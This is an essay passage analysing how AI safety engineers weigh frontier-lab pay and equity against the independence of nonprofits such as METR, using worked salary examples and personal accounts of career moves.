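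Suppose an engineer is offered a salary of $425,000 by Anthropic and $394,000 by METR, the middle of each range, and Anthropic adds shares worth $300,000 a year on paper. The engineer values the shares at half that, because their price may fall and anyone who leaves before they vest loses them, as Coxon did. Anthropic's pay is then worth $181,000 a year more than METR's. If the engineer also values access to the lab's models and computing power at $40,000 a year, METR is the better choice only if its independence is worth more than $221,000 a year to the engineer, or 56% of the METR salary.

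Tax makes the choice easier because it reduces the extra pay but not the value of independence. At a 45% rate, the additional $181,000 is about $100,000 after tax, and the engineer needs to value independence at only about $140,000.

The threshold depends heavily on the invented equity figure. Without any equity, it is $71,000 before tax. If the grant were worth $1 million a year on paper and the engineer still halved it, the threshold would be $571,000, above the top of METR's advertised range. With the original $300,000 grant and a $200,000 offer from FAR AI instead, it would be $415,000, about twice that offer. Probably few people value independence that highly, though many care about it.

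Equity can also affect how independent a job feels. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains Carlsmith's move from a large funder of safety work to a job designing Claude's character. Carlsmith planned to stay financially comfortable with leaving Anthropic or with its shares losing value, but recognised that some risk of distorted incentives would remain. One reader asked why Carlsmith was taking equity at all, since they thought someone whose work includes judging Claude shouldn't stand to lose huge sums for concluding that further training or deployment is unsafe.

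For someone who shares that reader's worry, a bigger equity grant raises w_L but lowers v_L, so a lab could add a lot of equity to an offer without making it much more attractive to that person. The drop in v_L is presumably small for most engineers.

### What labs offer besides money

Safety experiments on large models need a lot of computing power, and OpenAI's job advert *Researcher, Misalignment Research* lists it as one of the job's attractions, along with advanced models, tools and colleagues. The AI Security Institute also offers "ample compute", as well as access to several companies' models before release. Its transparency researchers can also compare reasoning traces (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) from more than one lab.

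METR has also narrowed the gap in access. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* describes researchers who work inside frontier labs to investigate incidents and test how well the labs monitor their own AI agents. Access to unreleased models is therefore a weaker reason than it was a few years ago to prefer a lab over METR or the institute, though it is still a strong reason to prefer a lab over a small nonprofit without access agreements.

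Almost no employer outside the frontier labs can offer the chance to change the product. OpenAI's alignment researchers put successful methods into the models that the company deploys. Google DeepMind's *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is Hiring for Applied Interpretability* recruited for a team that uses information from inside a model to make it safer in production. MATS Research's interviewees said that implementation can't be studied outside frontier labs, so an engineer who mainly wants to do that work has no equivalent job elsewhere. That engineer might choose Anthropic over METR even if METR offered the same pay.

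Carlini, the security researcher who left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, gives the most informative personal account because it includes the alternatives. Carlini spent several months choosing between Anthropic and starting a security nonprofit, and briefly considered a university post. The nonprofit was a realistic option because several funders were interested and much of the planning was done.

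Carlini chose Anthropic mainly for influence, because a company that trains large models can use research on their security before releasing them. Carlini also felt better at doing technical work than at advising others on theirs, which a founder or professor has to do. Finally, a bad job is easy to leave after two months, but founding a nonprofit would mean committing to it for at least two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money.

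The post doesn't mention pay. People may be reluctant to say in public that they moved for money, so the omission proves little, but someone with funders waiting evidently had other serious considerations. Carlini turned down starting a nonprofit, which is different from turning down a job at one. Only the point about influence would apply fully to a choice between Anthropic and METR, because a researcher who joined METR would also have managers and could also resign after two months.

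This account also suggests that freedom, and not just money, can draw people to a lab instead of a nonprofit. Carlini left DeepMind because getting papers approved had become too difficult. After more than 20 hours of conversations with Anthropic staff, from founders to junior researchers, Carlini concluded that the company treated safety research as something to publish. Carlini admitted to receiving some special treatment and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. A less famous engineer might therefore have less freedom in the same salary range.

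A move within a lab can have much more ordinary causes. In *Switching to AI Safety*, Irpan (2024) describes leaving Google DeepMind's robotics team for its safety team after eight years. Irpan lists what he calls boring personal reasons: he had been on the team longer than the last three managers, felt a need for a change, and had thought about moving three years earlier. He also had complicated feelings about AI safety, so wanting a change wasn't the only reason.

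The job-choice model can include internal transfers by subtracting the disadvantages of changing employers from v_O. An experienced engineer who goes to METR has to find it, pass its work tests, give up unvested shares and perhaps relocate. An internal transfer avoids nearly all of that, so even an engineer who would like METR's work slightly more could sensibly stay with their current employer.

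### What outside organisations offer

Working outside the labs has advantages that are easy to undervalue because they have no set monetary value, the most obvious being independence. In an older recruitment post, METR argued that a third party could give regulators independent input. METR's staff can publish a conclusion that a company dislikes and keep their jobs, although Anthropic can redact parts of what they write.

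Freedom to publish is less distinctive, because OpenAI's Alignment Science job includes research that outsiders can read, and the labs publish a good deal of safety work. But a lab decides what its researchers can publish, and a change of leadership or competitive pressure can make approval harder to get, as Carlini found at DeepMind. A researcher who would need much higher pay to give up publishing, like some of the biologists in *The Price of Silence*, may want a stronger guarantee than a manager's assurance.

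The freedom to choose a research agenda appeals most to senior people. FAR AI's *Research Scientist* invites senior researchers with a strong vision to propose new research directions. The AI Security Institute promises freedom to pursue research bets "without product pressure". Someone at a lab may have far more computing power but less say over how it is used. One experienced researcher can also change what a group of 35 people does, which is much harder in a company of several thousand.

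METR's practical attractions include catered meals, 21 weeks of parental leave and a full match on retirement contributions of up to 8% of salary. As a nonprofit, it can also sponsor American work visas without the annual lottery, which could be the deciding factor for an engineer from abroad. The AI Security Institute offers at least 25 days of annual leave and the chance to work with the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

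Some people, including Benton, object to working for a frontier developer at all. The academics in Frazier's account also turned the labs down. Even Carlini, who chose a lab, wrote that nobody should trust a company completely. He joined for a year at first and planned to reconsider if human-level AI began to look possible within two or three years. Many forecasters now expect it about that soon, so some people who reasoned the same way in 2025 may be weighing the choice differently now.

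Someone whose objections to frontier labs rule out working at Anthropic is available to METR whatever Anthropic pays, so labs and nonprofits compete mainly for people who could accept either. Those people would choose a nonprofit only if their objections to the labs outweighed equity and the chance to change a deployed model, which is probably true of only a minority.

### What people with both offers chose

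Nobody has published a survey or data on job offers that would test this. The closest evidence is SignalFire's 88% acceptance rate for technical offers from Anthropic, but probably few of the people who received those offers also had one from a nonprofit. Carlini had a real choice between a lab and a nonprofit, but one famous researcher's decision can't show what most people would do.

Even a small set of paired offers would help. Suppose 60 experienced people each had one offer from a lab and one from an outside organisation. Eight of the 20 people whom the lab offered up to $50,000 more chose it, as did 12 of the 20 offered $50,000 to $200,000 more and 18 of the 20 offered over $200,000 more. These figures suggest that half would choose the lab at a gap of roughly $75,000, so the typical person in this group would value the outside job's conditions at about $75,000 a year more than the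 lab's. A nonprofit could then work out whether a raise it could afford would make much difference.

The sample would still have Roy's problem, because only people who apply to both kinds of employer can get both offers. It would leave out Benton's most determined sympathisers, who never apply to labs, and engineers like Irpan, who move to a safety team without applying anywhere else. But it would describe the people labs and nonprofits compete for, and outside organisations already know many of their names. An employer that asks candidates who withdraw where they are going could also ask what the other job pays and how much of that is equity.
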